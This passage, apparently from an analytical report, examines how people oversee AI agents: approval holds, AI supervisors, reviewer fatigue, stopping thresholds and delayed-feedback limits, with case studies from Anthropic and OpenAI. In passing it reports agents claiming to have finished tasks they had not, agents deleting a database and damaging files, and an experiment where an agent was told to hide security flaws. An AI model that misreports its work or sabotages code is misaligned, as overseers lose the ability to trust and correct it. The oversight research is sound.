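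Bhadane and colleagues tested the second check on 42 scripted cases they wrote themselves. Without the check, 15 of the 23 actions that should have been stopped took effect, and with it only one did. But the number of actions sent to a person rose from five to 14 out of 43. The researchers deliberately chose a comparison system that never rechecked anything, and at least two of them have addresses at a company named after this kind of software. The test shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often approvals go out of date in practice.

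### Holding only the steps that depend on the answer

Nannini and colleagues propose that when an action is held for approval, only the steps that need its result should wait with it. Suppose a customer asks a retailer's agent to refund her last order, cancel tomorrow's delivery and close her account, and the retailer holds the account closure for review. The refund and cancellation go ahead, while the email confirming the closure waits. If the retailer froze everything, the parcel might leave the warehouse before a supervisor looked at the request. Once the supervisor decides, the software checks the waiting steps against current information before running them.

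The proposal affects safety as well as speed. If holding the deletion also froze the refund and the cancellation, the cost of waiting might rise from $5 to $25. That exceeds the $22.50 value of the check, so a retailer that followed the rule would stop holding deletions. Nannini and colleagues similarly argue that organisations tend to reduce the scope of oversight when it becomes a bottleneck.

Dependencies between steps can be difficult to identify. The refund needs the order record that the deletion would destroy, even though it doesn't need the deletion's result, so the software has to track the sequence of steps as well as the data that passes between them. Some steps are linked only by their purpose. If the customer wanted to close her account because she thought that was the only way to get a refund, the deletion no longer makes sense once the refund arrives, although no data passes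 between the two steps. Nannini and colleagues propose the idea as a requirement for future systems and do not test it.

### Can a supervisor recognise the mistake in time?

A hold helps only if the reviewer can spot a mistake before seeing its consequences. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested whether AI models can do this in a simulated online retailer. An agent handled back-office tasks such as compensation for late deliveries and product recalls. Before each refund, cancellation, email, stock change or declaration that the task was finished, a second model, the supervisor, saw the run so far and the agent's next action. The supervisor could let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it with another. It did not know whether the run would otherwise fail.

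Canale and Soulis used 87 recorded runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success. To measure an intervention's effect, they restored the simulation to the moment before it, let the agent continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own original action, and compared the success rates. This avoids crediting the supervisor for runs in which the agent would have recovered anyway. They also deducted 5 points for each intervention to account for the interruption.

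After the deduction, all five supervisors raised the success rate, with average gains ranging from 18.1 to 29.1 points. The best two were Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, and the difference between them was too small to rank them. They also produced the most text at each decision, about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens (fragments of words), compared with 1,000 for the weakest supervisor. Supervisors that miss less may therefore take longer to decide, although five models are too few to establish this.

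The retailer should be careful about relying on the experiment's false-alarm figures. The supervisors intervened needlessly in between one and eight of the 25 successful runs, which did little damage because the agent generally completed the task anyway. But 71% of the runs in the experiment were heading for failure. If only 1% were, a supervisor that interrupted three in every 25 good runs, as DeepSeek's model did, would interrupt about 1,200 good runs in 10,000 to reach 100 bad ones. The simulated retailer also had far more irreversible actions than Anthropic's customers. A run had 17 points where the supervisor could step in, and the failed runs averaged 66 steps, so roughly a quarter of the agent's actions required a check.

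Canale and Soulis also gave four of the supervisors the complete record of each failed run, told them that it had failed, and asked for one correction. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points this way, but by only 30.6 points on the same runs when it had to intervene live. In live runs, it tended to step in early and make the agent read a document or an order, which left the agent free to repeat its mistake later. The other three models showed no clear gap. One model in four is limited evidence, but it is enough reason for a retailer to test a supervisor on live decisions before relying on it, even if it explains past failures well.

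The agents in the experiment were small models, and one model produced 41 of the 62 failures. Canale and Soulis kept only mistakes that an agent made repeatedly, and these may be easier or harder to catch than occasional ones. They did not test human supervisors.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

People may miss more than the 10% in the retailer's example. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts and that many stop paying close attention. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, so the 93% does not prove inattention. Showing people harmful requests and counting how many they approve gives better evidence.

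*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants first wrote their own rules for which actions the agent could take, could never take, and had to ask about. These participants then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that the agent asked about, compared with 40.3% and 46.1% in the other two conditions.

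The rules reduced the average number of prompts to 10.9, compared with 18 for participants who decided on every action. The approval results suggest that people do not read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them. However, the rules also blocked 31 overreaching actions automatically, so the remaining prompts were a different mix. Even if those 31 are counted as successes, 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead. People in an experiment have less to lose than employees handling real accounts, so the rates may differ in a workplace.

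If the retailer's supervisors missed 66.8% of harmful deletions, the check would be worth $8.30 instead of $22.50. If they missed 80%, it would be worth $5, the same as it costs, and the retailer would gain nothing by holding deletions for approval. The retailer can measure how many its supervisors miss by adding a few invented requests to the approval queue, as it can plant fake refunds to test its other checks.

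In Anthropic's usage data, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that experienced users had switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but not every interruption is oversight. In 17% of interruptions, the user stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because it had already helped enough. An interruption also would not have saved the database that an agent deleted in nine seconds.

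The wording of an approval prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval ("YOLO mode"), and in 31 the prompt gave a command without explaining what it would do to the files, with some reports in both groups. The study covers only cases of damage, so it doesn't show how often either practice leads to damage. Still, a supervisor who sees only "delete account 48213" has little basis for a decision. She could judge the request better if it said "permanently erase six years of orders" and included the customer's own message, "please stop emailing me".

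### Harm from small steps

The hold rule lets each refund in the example through when applied to it alone, and it would do the same for the next twenty to the same customer. The retailer can partly fix this by applying the rule to a running total of each customer's refunds. Suppose one in five customers who receive a fifth refund within a month is benefiting from a fault, and that 20 more refunds would follow before the monthly comparison. Checking the fifth refund would then protect against 21 losses of $10. This makes the check worth 20% × 90% × $210, or $37.80, so the retailer should hold the refund.

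Running totals work only for patterns that someone has thought to count. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. The agent has a good reason for declining each individual meeting, such as a full diary or an unfamiliar name. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the agent turns away mostly students, whom the leader considers it her duty to supervise. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript whenever it seems relevant to a conversation, until half a dozen people have this confidential work.

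They argue from such cases that reactive oversight, which means intervening in response to what an agent does, has structural limits. Reviewing every action would remove the autonomy that made the agent useful, while reviewing patterns would come too late because the harm becomes visible only after the pattern has formed. The person in charge must therefore also set out in advance what the agent is for, what it may do, which values it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back. They call this *anticipatory oversight*. It supplements reactive oversight, and the person in charge revises her instructions as she inspects what the agent has done.

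The objection to reviewing every action is its cost. Holding all 120 refunds an hour would cost the retailer an unreasonable $240, while holding two deletions an hour costs $10. For volumes in between, a supervisor like those in ReplayRCA can examine far more actions than a person could. Much of the objection therefore doesn't apply to holding only selected actions. Baum and colleagues would probably agree, since their scheme includes conditions under which the agent must stop and ask.

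Their argument about patterns is stronger. Software could alert the research leader when the agent declines a third student in a week, well before the damage is complete, but only if somebody has already decided that students matter more than journalists. Faster monitoring doesn't remove the need for that decision. Similarly, the retailer can't count refunds per customer until someone decides that repeated refunds are suspicious.

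However, Baum and colleagues accept that people can't write down everything they care about beforehand. The research leader may discover how much she cares about supervising students only when she looks back at a week of refusals. Anticipatory oversight therefore depends on after-the-fact review to improve its instructions, so it suffers from the same delays. The review also needs reliable records. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks that the underlying system showed were incomplete, so the research leader should check the agent's account against her calendar and sent mail. Even if she does this every Friday, the students turned away in the first week will already have missed their meetings. If she does it only once a term, every student turned away that term will have missed theirs.

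## Acting on a warning that has not been verified

A weekly review of an agent's work may turn up a warning sign without showing whether anything is wrong. Someone must then decide whether to let the agent continue during the investigation or order a *provisional stop*. A provisional stop suspends all or part of a system before anyone has verified the warning, and sets a date or condition for reviewing the suspension.

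Suppose a complaint suggests that the retailer's agent is putting customers' home addresses into its replies to other customers, and staff need time to search the logs. If the warning is true, the agent exposes ten customers' addresses an hour, causing about $500 of harm to each customer. Switching the agent off costs $500 an hour in lost service.

### The stopping threshold

If the warning is true, running on does $5,000 of harm an hour but preserves $500 of service, so it is $4,500 an hour worse than stopping. Call this cost *h*. If the warning is false, stopping is $500 an hour worse than running on. Call this *s*. If the warning is true with probability *q* and the check takes *T* hours, the retailer should stop when

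*q* × *h* × *T* > (1 − *q*) × *s* × *T*

*T* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

*q* > *s* / (*h* + *s*)

For the retailer, the threshold is 500/5,000, or 10%. The length of the check doesn't affect the decision, because both costs grow at the same rate. A week-long check means a week-long outage if the retailer pauses the system, or a week of leaks if it keeps the system running and the warning is true.

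The answer depends on whose losses count. Suppose customers bear $4,000 of the $4,500 and the retailer only $500. A retailer that considers only its own losses will not stop until the warning is 50% likely to be true. At 30%, it would keep running at an expected cost of $1,350 an hour to the retailer and its customers together, even though the expected cost of stopping would be $350.

### When stopping has a fixed cost

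Some costs of stopping don't depend on how long the stop lasts. The retailer might have to pay $10,000 to bring in temporary staff, even for an hour. This fixed cost, *F*, counts only against a false warning, because if the warning is true the retailer will have to stop and pay it anyway once the check is finished. The condition becomes

*q* > (*sT* + *F*) / (*hT* + *sT* + *F*)

and *T* no longer cancels.

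| Length of the check | Stop if the warning is at least this likely |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 70% |
| 6 hours | 33% |
| 24 hours | 17% |
| 72 hours | 12% |

If checking a warning takes an hour, it is usually better to wait for the result than to risk spending $10,000 on a false alarm. As the check gets longer, the fixed cost matters less, and the threshold for acting before the result arrives falls towards 10%.

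This makes optimistic estimates dangerous. Suppose the warning is 30% likely to be true and staff promise an answer within an hour. Given that estimate, it is sensible for the retailer to keep running. If the hour passes and staff promise an answer in another hour, the same calculation gives the same result, and this can repeat all day. After 24 hours, the expected cost of running is $32,400, compared with $15,400 for stopping at the start. The retailer should therefore base its decision on how long past checks took, not on how long staff hope this one will take.

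### Estimating whether a warning is true

The chance that a warning is true depends on how common the fault is as well as how accurate the monitor is. Suppose a leak occurs on one day in 200, and the provider's monitor issues a warning on 90% of days with a leak and 1% of days without one. Over 20,000 days, there would be 100 days with a leak, and the monitor would issue a warning on 90 of them. It would also issue a warning on 199 of the 19,900 days without a leak. So 90 of the 289 warnings, or 31%, would be true.

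The retailer has a different signal, customer complaints. Suppose customers complain about a leaked address on 20% of the days with a leak and, through some misunderstanding, on 1% of the other days. A complaint alone then indicates a real leak only 9% of the time. But if false flags and false complaints arise independently, a warning is about 90% likely to be true when a flag and a complaint arrive on the same day.

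With the $10,000 fixed cost and a one-hour check, neither company would stop the agent on its own evidence, but both would if they shared their evidence. But they should be careful about adding up signals from a common source. If a harmless marketing email confused both the customer and the monitor, the second signal adds little evidence.

### What irreversible harm adds

When harm is permanent, *h* is larger. If the agent were paying $5,000 an hour in mistaken refunds and the retailer could recover 80% of it, the retailer would permanently lose only $1,000 an hour. After deducting the $500 of preserved service, *h* would be $500 and the threshold 50%. The retailer can't recall a leaked address, so the full $5,000 counts and the threshold is 10%.

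Irreversibility also makes it valuable to postpone a decision. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if preserved. A society that preserves the area can still develop it later, but one that develops it may be unable to restore it. If better information is coming, preservation is therefore worth more than a simple comparison of average costs and benefits suggests. Arrow and Fisher called the difference *quasi-option value*.

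Suppose the retailer's agent is about to begin a permanent clean-up of old accounts when the retailer receives a warning that customers still need some of the records. If the warning is false, the clean-up saves $10,000. If it is true, which is 20% likely, the clean-up does $30,000 of damage. Going ahead tonight is worth $2,000 on average, so a manager who compares it only with cancelling would go ahead. But if a check tomorrow will show whether the warning is true, the retailer can suspend the clean-up tonight and run it only if the warning is false. That is worth $8,000 on average, less the cost of a day's delay, so the retailer should wait unless the delay costs more than $6,000.

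The stopping threshold already includes this value, because it comes from comparing stopping the agent until the check is finished with letting it run until then. A manager who thinks the only choices are keeping the agent and withdrawing it for good will miss this value.

Pausing a system after an unverified warning is most valuable when the possible harm is large and permanent, and when reliable information will arrive soon enough to change the decision. If nobody is investigating, the pause will not lead to a better-informed decision. Pausing can also cause permanent harm. For example, if an agent schedules urgent hospital appointments, an outage may permanently harm patients, while staff could correct a wrongly booked room. Keeping the agent running while somebody checks the warning may then leave more options open.

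### Whether stepping in helps

The threshold assumes that a stop prevents the harm. A milder response is to interrupt the agent mid-task and let it try again, but this can make things worse. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Intervention Paradox*, using a small language model, the critic, to watch agents and predict which runs would fail. Given one sample from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or left the action in place and added a warning.

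Let *r* be the recovery rate, the share of failing runs that the interventions turn into successes. Let *d* be the disruption rate, the share of successful runs that they turn into failures. If a proportion *p* of runs would fail without any intervention, the success rate changes by *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*. Intervening therefore helps when

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

This is the stopping threshold again, with *r* in place of *h* and *d* in place of *s*.

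In a 50-task pilot on simulated household chores, one agent failed about 89% of the time. The interventions recovered roughly 12% of its failures and disrupted 56% of its successes. At those rates, intervening helps only if the agent fails more than about 82% of the time, so a small gain was predicted. On the full set of 202 chores, the agent's success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6% with the added warnings. The results were worse where agents usually succeeded. On 100 questions that required combining several facts, none of the interventions beat leaving the agents alone. The success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to below 40% on those questions, and from 47% to 17% at best on 30 assistant tasks.

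The interruptions themselves seem to have caused most of the drop in success. On the questions, one agent succeeded 57% of the time without interruptions, 51% with the critic, and 49% when the researchers interrupted it equally often at random. Nearly all the losses came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Even a perfect predictor that interrupted only failing runs would have raised the success rate by no more than about 4 to 8 percentage points.

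Vasudev and colleagues used a small critic, two crude interventions and three agents, and they warn against applying their rates elsewhere. The supervisors that Canale and Soulis tested did much better, but they rarely ruined a good run when they interrupted it needlessly, so *d* was probably much lower.

Counting successes also treats every failure as equally bad. Suppose 1% of the retailer's conversations leak an address, and interruptions prevent half of the leaks but spoil 5% of the good conversations. Interrupting would raise the success rate only if more than about 9% of conversations leaked, so by that measure the retailer shouldn't interrupt. But if a leak costs $500 and a spoiled conversation costs $10, interrupting saves an average of $2.50 per conversation in leaks and loses about $0.50 in spoiled conversations. A pilot should therefore record the cost of each failure as well as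 the number of failures.

Interventions can also come too late. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robot arms handling objects. They saved the simulation's state at regular intervals and restarted it several times from each saved point, either letting the robot carry on or first running a fixed recovery routine. In one of their main tests, 34 of 66 failed runs contained at least one point from which the robot still had an estimated 50% chance of success, while the other 32 contained none. Without the recovery routine, only 14 of the 66 contained such a point.

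When a run was recoverable, the last point at which it could be recovered was typically step 64 of 220. One simple monitor raised an alarm when the robot stopped making progress, but on failing runs this happened at step 133 on average, so an overseer who acted promptly on the alarm would often have been too late.

The study also evaluated a third response, stopping the robot and starting again. The cost of a reset resembles the fixed cost *F*, and the researchers assumed that it equalled the cost of ten typical successful runs. At that level, even an ideal detector that flagged every failure immediately could interrupt only 2.0–3.3% of good runs before resetting stopped being worthwhile, and the simple monitor interrupted about 7%. In the two main settings, none of the real monitors clearly did better than never intervening. Using the recovery routine instead of a reset reduced the excess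 cost by a factor of 3 to 13.

These figures understate the benefit of stopping for the retailer. Every failed robot ran out of time, so stopping early saved time but prevented no damage. The figures also come entirely from simulation. For both the robots and the retailer, though, an alarm's value depends on what people can still do when it sounds.

### Stopping part of the system

The retailer can restrict the agent without stopping it entirely. In the address example, it could reduce the agent's workload, block its access to addresses, or suspend one customer's account if most of the leaks seem to come from that customer's conversations. The table gives the expected hourly cost of each measure, including continuing harm and lost service but not fixed costs.

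| Measure | Leaks that continue | Service lost per hour | Cost if the warning is 5% likely | Cost if it is 30% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on | 100% | $0 | $250 | $1,500 |
| Halve the workload | 50% | $250 | $375 | $1,000 |
| Block access to addresses | 10% | $50 | $75 | $200 |
| Suspend one customer | 20% | $5 | $55 | $305 |
| Stop completely | 0% | $500 | $500 | $500 |

Blocking access to addresses is better than continuing unchanged once the warning is about 1% likely to be true. A full stop is better than blocking access only when that likelihood is above 90%. The retailer can therefore act on much weaker evidence when a narrow measure is available.

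Halving the workload is never the best choice because it reduces leaks and useful service in the same proportion. Rate limits work better against faults that make an agent speed up. If the retailer normally pays 120 refunds an hour, a limit of 150 an hour has almost no effect on an ordinary day. During a six-hour fault, it would cap refunds at 900 instead of the 6,000 the payment software would otherwise accept.

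Narrow measures depend on a correct diagnosis. If there is a 50% chance that the addresses are leaking by some other route, blocking access will stop only 45% of the leaks on average. At a 30% chance that the warning is true, the expected cost of blocking access then rises from $200 an hour to $875, and the retailer should stop the whole agent instead. When nobody knows the cause, it may be sensible to stop everything first and then restore the parts that staff can clear.

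OpenAI has adopted some graduated measures of this kind for ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*, ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which someone fixates on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account if this happens repeatedly. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that users who request sexual material involving children also lose access for 24 hours and see a warning that directs them to specialised support. A short suspension limits the harm from a mistake, but neither source includes evidence of how often it changes what people do.

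### Two warnings from 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI each faced a serious warning about users in 2025. Both banned accounts, but they made different decisions about whom to tell.

| | GTG-1002 (Anthropic) | Tumbler Ridge (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Mid-September 2025 | June 2025 |
| Action on accounts | Anthropic bans accounts as it identifies them, over ten days | OpenAI bans the account in June |
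| Telling others | During the same ten days, Anthropic notifies some affected organisations and works with authorities | OpenAI considers telling the police and decides against it, then contacts them after the attack of 10 February 2026 |

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the company's coding agent to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of these attempts succeeded. It calls the group GTG-1002 and believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it.

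Anthropic began banning accounts before it fully understood the campaign. Early bans could have alerted the attackers and deprived investigators of some evidence, but each additional day of access could have allowed another intrusion. The attackers were working through Anthropic's service, so a ban directly reduced what they could do. Anthropic's report, published on 13 November 2025, doesn't give the date when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took or how much harm the bans prevented.

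In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, human reviewers examined it, and OpenAI banned it. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that staff considered referring the account to the police but decided that the conversations did not warrant it. More than seven months later, on 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

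O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. The company had not found the "credible and imminent planning" its rule required. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it discovered the account that day. Its new criteria allowed for a user who never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack but may still pose an imminent risk. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes the same criteria.

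The ban could do little about a danger outside ChatGPT. It didn't end the attacker's use of the service either, since OpenAI discovered a second account after her name became public. A referral might have led someone to intervene in person, although nobody can know whether the police would have acted or succeeded. A provider should therefore ask whether the harm depends on its service. If it doesn't, cutting off access may be the wrong measure, even if done promptly.

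O'Leary wrote that the work on the new criteria took place "several months" before her letter, so it probably began before the attack. If the new rule was in force by then, reviewing accounts banned under the old one might have led to a referral. A company that lowers its referral threshold should review recent cases that fell just short of the old one.

The parties still dispute what OpenAI knew. British Columbia sued the company on 21 September 2026 (Narcity, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). The province alleges that reviewers judged the risk credible and recommended a referral, but that the company's leadership refused (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*, 2026). No court had ruled on these claims by the end of October. By then OpenAI was contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner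 to produce related documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Without seeing the conversations, outsiders can't say how strong the warning looked in June 2025. They also don't know how many people had similar conversations and never hurt anyone.

### The case against a low threshold

Under the threshold formula, a very large harm justifies acting on almost any suspicion. Suppose an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a false report to the police. If reporting the attacker always prevented the attack, the formula would justify reporting about 10,000 innocent people to find one attacker. If reporting the attacker worked one time in ten, the formula would still justify reporting about 1,000. But police who received that many reports would have less time for each, so reports would become less effective as their number grew.

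OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. The total therefore does not indicate how many were justified.

One OpenAI referral concerned a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI had to decide whether to refer him without knowing if he was guilty. The referral may have saved the boy's life, but if the farmer is innocent, he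 has lost nearly two months of freedom, as well as contact with his son.

Other referrals have had clearer results. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), an article from the South Korean outlet iNews24, describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he planned to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. Companies and police are more likely to publicise such cases than visits that find nothing, so the published cases don't establish how accurate referrals are.

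Privacy is another objection. People who fear that telling a chatbot about a violent thought will bring the police may stop talking about it, including to a system that might have directed them to help. British Columbia replies that OpenAI already had the attacker's name, email and approximate location, and that its privacy policy let it share data with authorities to protect the public. That reply rebuts the claim that privacy prevented this referral, but it doesn't show that companies should generally report people on weaker evidence.

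A low threshold for stopping a whole service also causes harm. If the provider cuts off the retailer over a doubtful flag, every customer loses support, including those with urgent problems. Hostile people can also exploit a low threshold. If the retailer shuts down its agent after any complaint of a leak, a competitor can send a false complaint during the retailer's busiest week. The retailer can reduce this risk by taking a narrow measure first and stopping the agent completely only after a second, independent signal.

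Better evidence can reduce false accusations without raising the threshold. The Indian Express reports that in early tests, OpenAI's new classifier for images of child sexual abuse flagged 48% fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones. If 25 of every 100 flagged images had been abusive before, the new classifier would flag 52 to find the same 25, so the chance that a flag was correct would rise from 25% to about 48%.

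## Adjusting limits when results arrive late

The retailer decides once per warning whether to stop its agent, but it adjusts its ordinary limits repeatedly. If mistaken refunds cost too much, it lowers the refund limit, and if it finds the limit too strict, it raises it again. Each change relies on figures from an earlier period. When those figures are old enough, a series of reasonable corrections can make the problem worse.

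### How old figures cause overcorrection

Suppose the refund limit is $200 and the right limit, which the retailer doesn't know, is $160. Every dollar above $160 adds $10 a week in mistaken refunds. The retailer gets a weekly report that is always two weeks old. The report shows losses $400 above what the retailer will accept, so the retailer calculates that the limit is $40 too high.

The retailer lowers the limit by the full $40, which solves the problem. But the next report covers a week when the limit was still $200. It shows the same $400 excess, so the retailer lowers the limit to $120, and a week later to $80. Then the reports show losses well below the acceptable level, and the retailer raises the limit until it reaches $320 in week 8. Three weeks later the limit is zero and the agent can't pay any refunds.

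A simple equation describes this behaviour:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k × x(t−D)

Here x(t) is the distance from the right limit in week t, k is the share of the reported distance that the retailer corrects each week, and D is the age of the figures in weeks. In the example, k is 1 and D is 2. The distance shrinks towards zero only if k is positive and below

2 sin(π / (2(2D + 1)))

The formula comes from the borderline case, in which the distance swings back and forth in a steady wave. Suppose the wave advances by an angle θ each week. The change from one week to the next is then a wave 2 sin(θ/2) times as tall as the original. The equation sets this change equal to −k times the distance D weeks earlier, so k = 2 sin(θ/2). The two sides must also peak at the same time, which requires θ = π/(2D + 1). Substituting this value into the expression for k gives the formula, and one full swing takes 4D +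 2 weeks.

| Age of the figures (D) | Swings grow if k is above | The limit overshoots if k is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 weeks | 2 | 1 |
| 1 week | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 weeks | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 5 weeks | 0.28 | 0.07 |

With figures two weeks old, the retailer can correct up to 62% of the reported distance each week and still eventually settle on the right limit. To avoid overshooting, it can correct only about 15%. The next table shows the limit in dollars when the retailer corrects 100% or 40% of the distance, and when a second party also makes corrections.

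| Week | Retailer corrects 100% | Retailer corrects 40% | Retailer and provider each correct 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 160 | 184 | 168 |
| 2 | 120 | 168 | 136 |
| 3 | 80 | 152 | 104 |
| 4 | 80 | 142 | 98 |
| 5 | 120 | 139 | 117 |
| 6 | 200 | 142 | 162 |
| 7 | 280 | 149 | 212 |
| 8 | 320 | 158 | 246 |
| 9 | 280 | 165 | 245 |
| 10 | 160 | 169 | 204 |
| 11 | 0 | 170 | 135 |

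In the last column, the provider sees the same losses and adjusts how willing its model is to pay large refunds. Each week its change affects losses as much as the retailer's, and neither company tells the other. The column shows the refund limit that would have the same effect as both changes combined. A correction of 40% would be safe for either company alone, but together they correct 80%, and the swings grow. Each company could check its own calculations and find nothing wrong. If losses fall about twice as fast as the retailer expects from its own change, it has good reason to ask who else is making changes.

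Real losses rarely follow a straight line, and report delays vary. A refund limit also can't go below zero, so the swings would eventually stop growing, though they might never die out. In practice, the retailer also has to estimate how much each dollar of the limit affects losses. If the true effect is twice its estimate, the retailer corrects twice as strongly as it intended, as if a second party were involved.

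### A bound on the average harm

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way of adjusting an agent's caution that does not require anyone to know the strength of each correction in advance. The agent suggests several actions and rates how useful each would be. Weaker overseers, such as smaller models, score each suggestion and also score a cautious default, which for the retailer could be passing the case to an employee. An action receives a larger penalty the more its scores differ from those of the default. The software then picks the action with the highest value of

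usefulness − λ × penalty

At λ = 0, it ignores the overseers. Above some threshold, it always chooses the default.

After each round, the software observes a loss ℓ between 0 (harmless) and 1, and updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α)

where α is the average loss that the retailer will tolerate and η is the step size. With a target of 5% and a step of 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005.

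When results arrive late, the software makes the same adjustment for each result in the round when it arrives. Several results may arrive together, and some rounds may bring none. Overman and Bayati assume that every loss comes to light within D rounds, and prove that the average loss over the first t + 1 rounds is then at most

α + (G/η + 1 + D) / (t + 1)

where G is how far below the threshold λ started. The delay therefore adds D/(t + 1) to the bound. With a delay of 10 rounds, this is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 1,000. It covers the harmful actions that the agent has already taken, but that nobody has reported, when λ reaches the threshold.

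The delay term falls to one percentage point once about 100 times the delay has passed. A retailer that learns of mistaken refunds after one day reaches that point in about 100 days. A retailer that learns of them after 30 days needs about 3,000 days, or more than eight years. It will probably have replaced the agent by then.

The bound also doesn't prevent overcorrection. Suppose λ is just below the threshold, and the agent takes 11 harmful actions before the first report arrives. The reports then raise λ by about 1.05 in total, and the agent may choose the default for about 200 rounds while λ falls back. A smaller step size wouldn't shorten this period, because λ would rise less but also fall more slowly. Since the method keeps the average at 5%, 11 losses have to be spread over 220 rounds.

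In tests, the method kept close to its targets. Overman and Bayati gave an agent 300 software-repair tasks and had it write three patches for each. Half the time, they secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten overseers running on a smaller model saw each patch and four random files from the project. With a target of 5%, the software chose flawed patches in 5.0% of tasks, compared with 55.0% without oversight. But the chosen patches fixed only 14.3% of the problems, compared with 29.0% without oversight. Always choosing the least thorough patch fixed 12.0%, so oversight removed most of the benefit of using more thorough patches.

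In a text adventure game lasting 100 steps, violations averaged 6.2% against a 5% target, probably because 100 steps were too few for the starting terms in the bound to become small. Both experiments used software that received each result immediately, so they support the method in general but don't test the delay bound, which relies on the proof.

The proof assumes that someone eventually reports each loss. If customers report only half of the mistaken deletions and the software counts the rest as harmless, it could meet a 5% target while the true rate is 10%. Similarly, if the judge of harm consistently underrates it, the average loss can stay above the target indefinitely, whereas random errors tend to cancel out over time.

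A low average also doesn't rule out a disaster. Each event counts for at most 1, so one catastrophe in 1,000 rounds raises the average by only 0.001. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement checks on individual actions. The method also needs a harmless default, which may not exist for an agent that schedules urgent hospital appointments.

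### Allowing for everything that may have happened since

When a car approaches a pedestrian, keeping the average number of collisions low isn't enough. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) study *shields*, programs that check each action before it takes effect and replace any that could lead to a forbidden state. A shield with delayed information can't check actions against the current situation, as an ordinary shield does, so it can allow an action only if the action is safe in every situation that could have developed since its latest observation.

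In their driving simulation, a pedestrian can move one metre in any direction every half-second. If the car's information is 1.5 seconds old, the pedestrian may be up to three metres from where the sensors last detected him, and the shield must allow for every position within that distance. It must also store the commands the car has issued since that observation, because these affect where the car is now.

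In a simpler simulation, Cano Córdoba and colleagues measured how much this caution interferes with a robot's task. The robot collected treasures on a grid while a child chased it, and the shield had to prevent collisions. As the delay grew from zero to three steps, one version of the shield intervened 122.0 times per 2,000 steps instead of 90.9, and the robot collected 26.8 treasures instead of 42.5. In the driving tests, longer delays made the shield brake earlier, often for dangers that never appeared. The cars avoided a collision in every scenario tested.

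In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proves that if a safe strategy exists in this kind of model, so does a least restrictive shield. This shield intervenes only where every other correct shield with the same information and memory would have to. The delay therefore makes some extra interventions unavoidable. In the driving tests, the researchers also added some avoidable caution by deliberately overestimating how fast cars accelerate and underestimating how well they brake.

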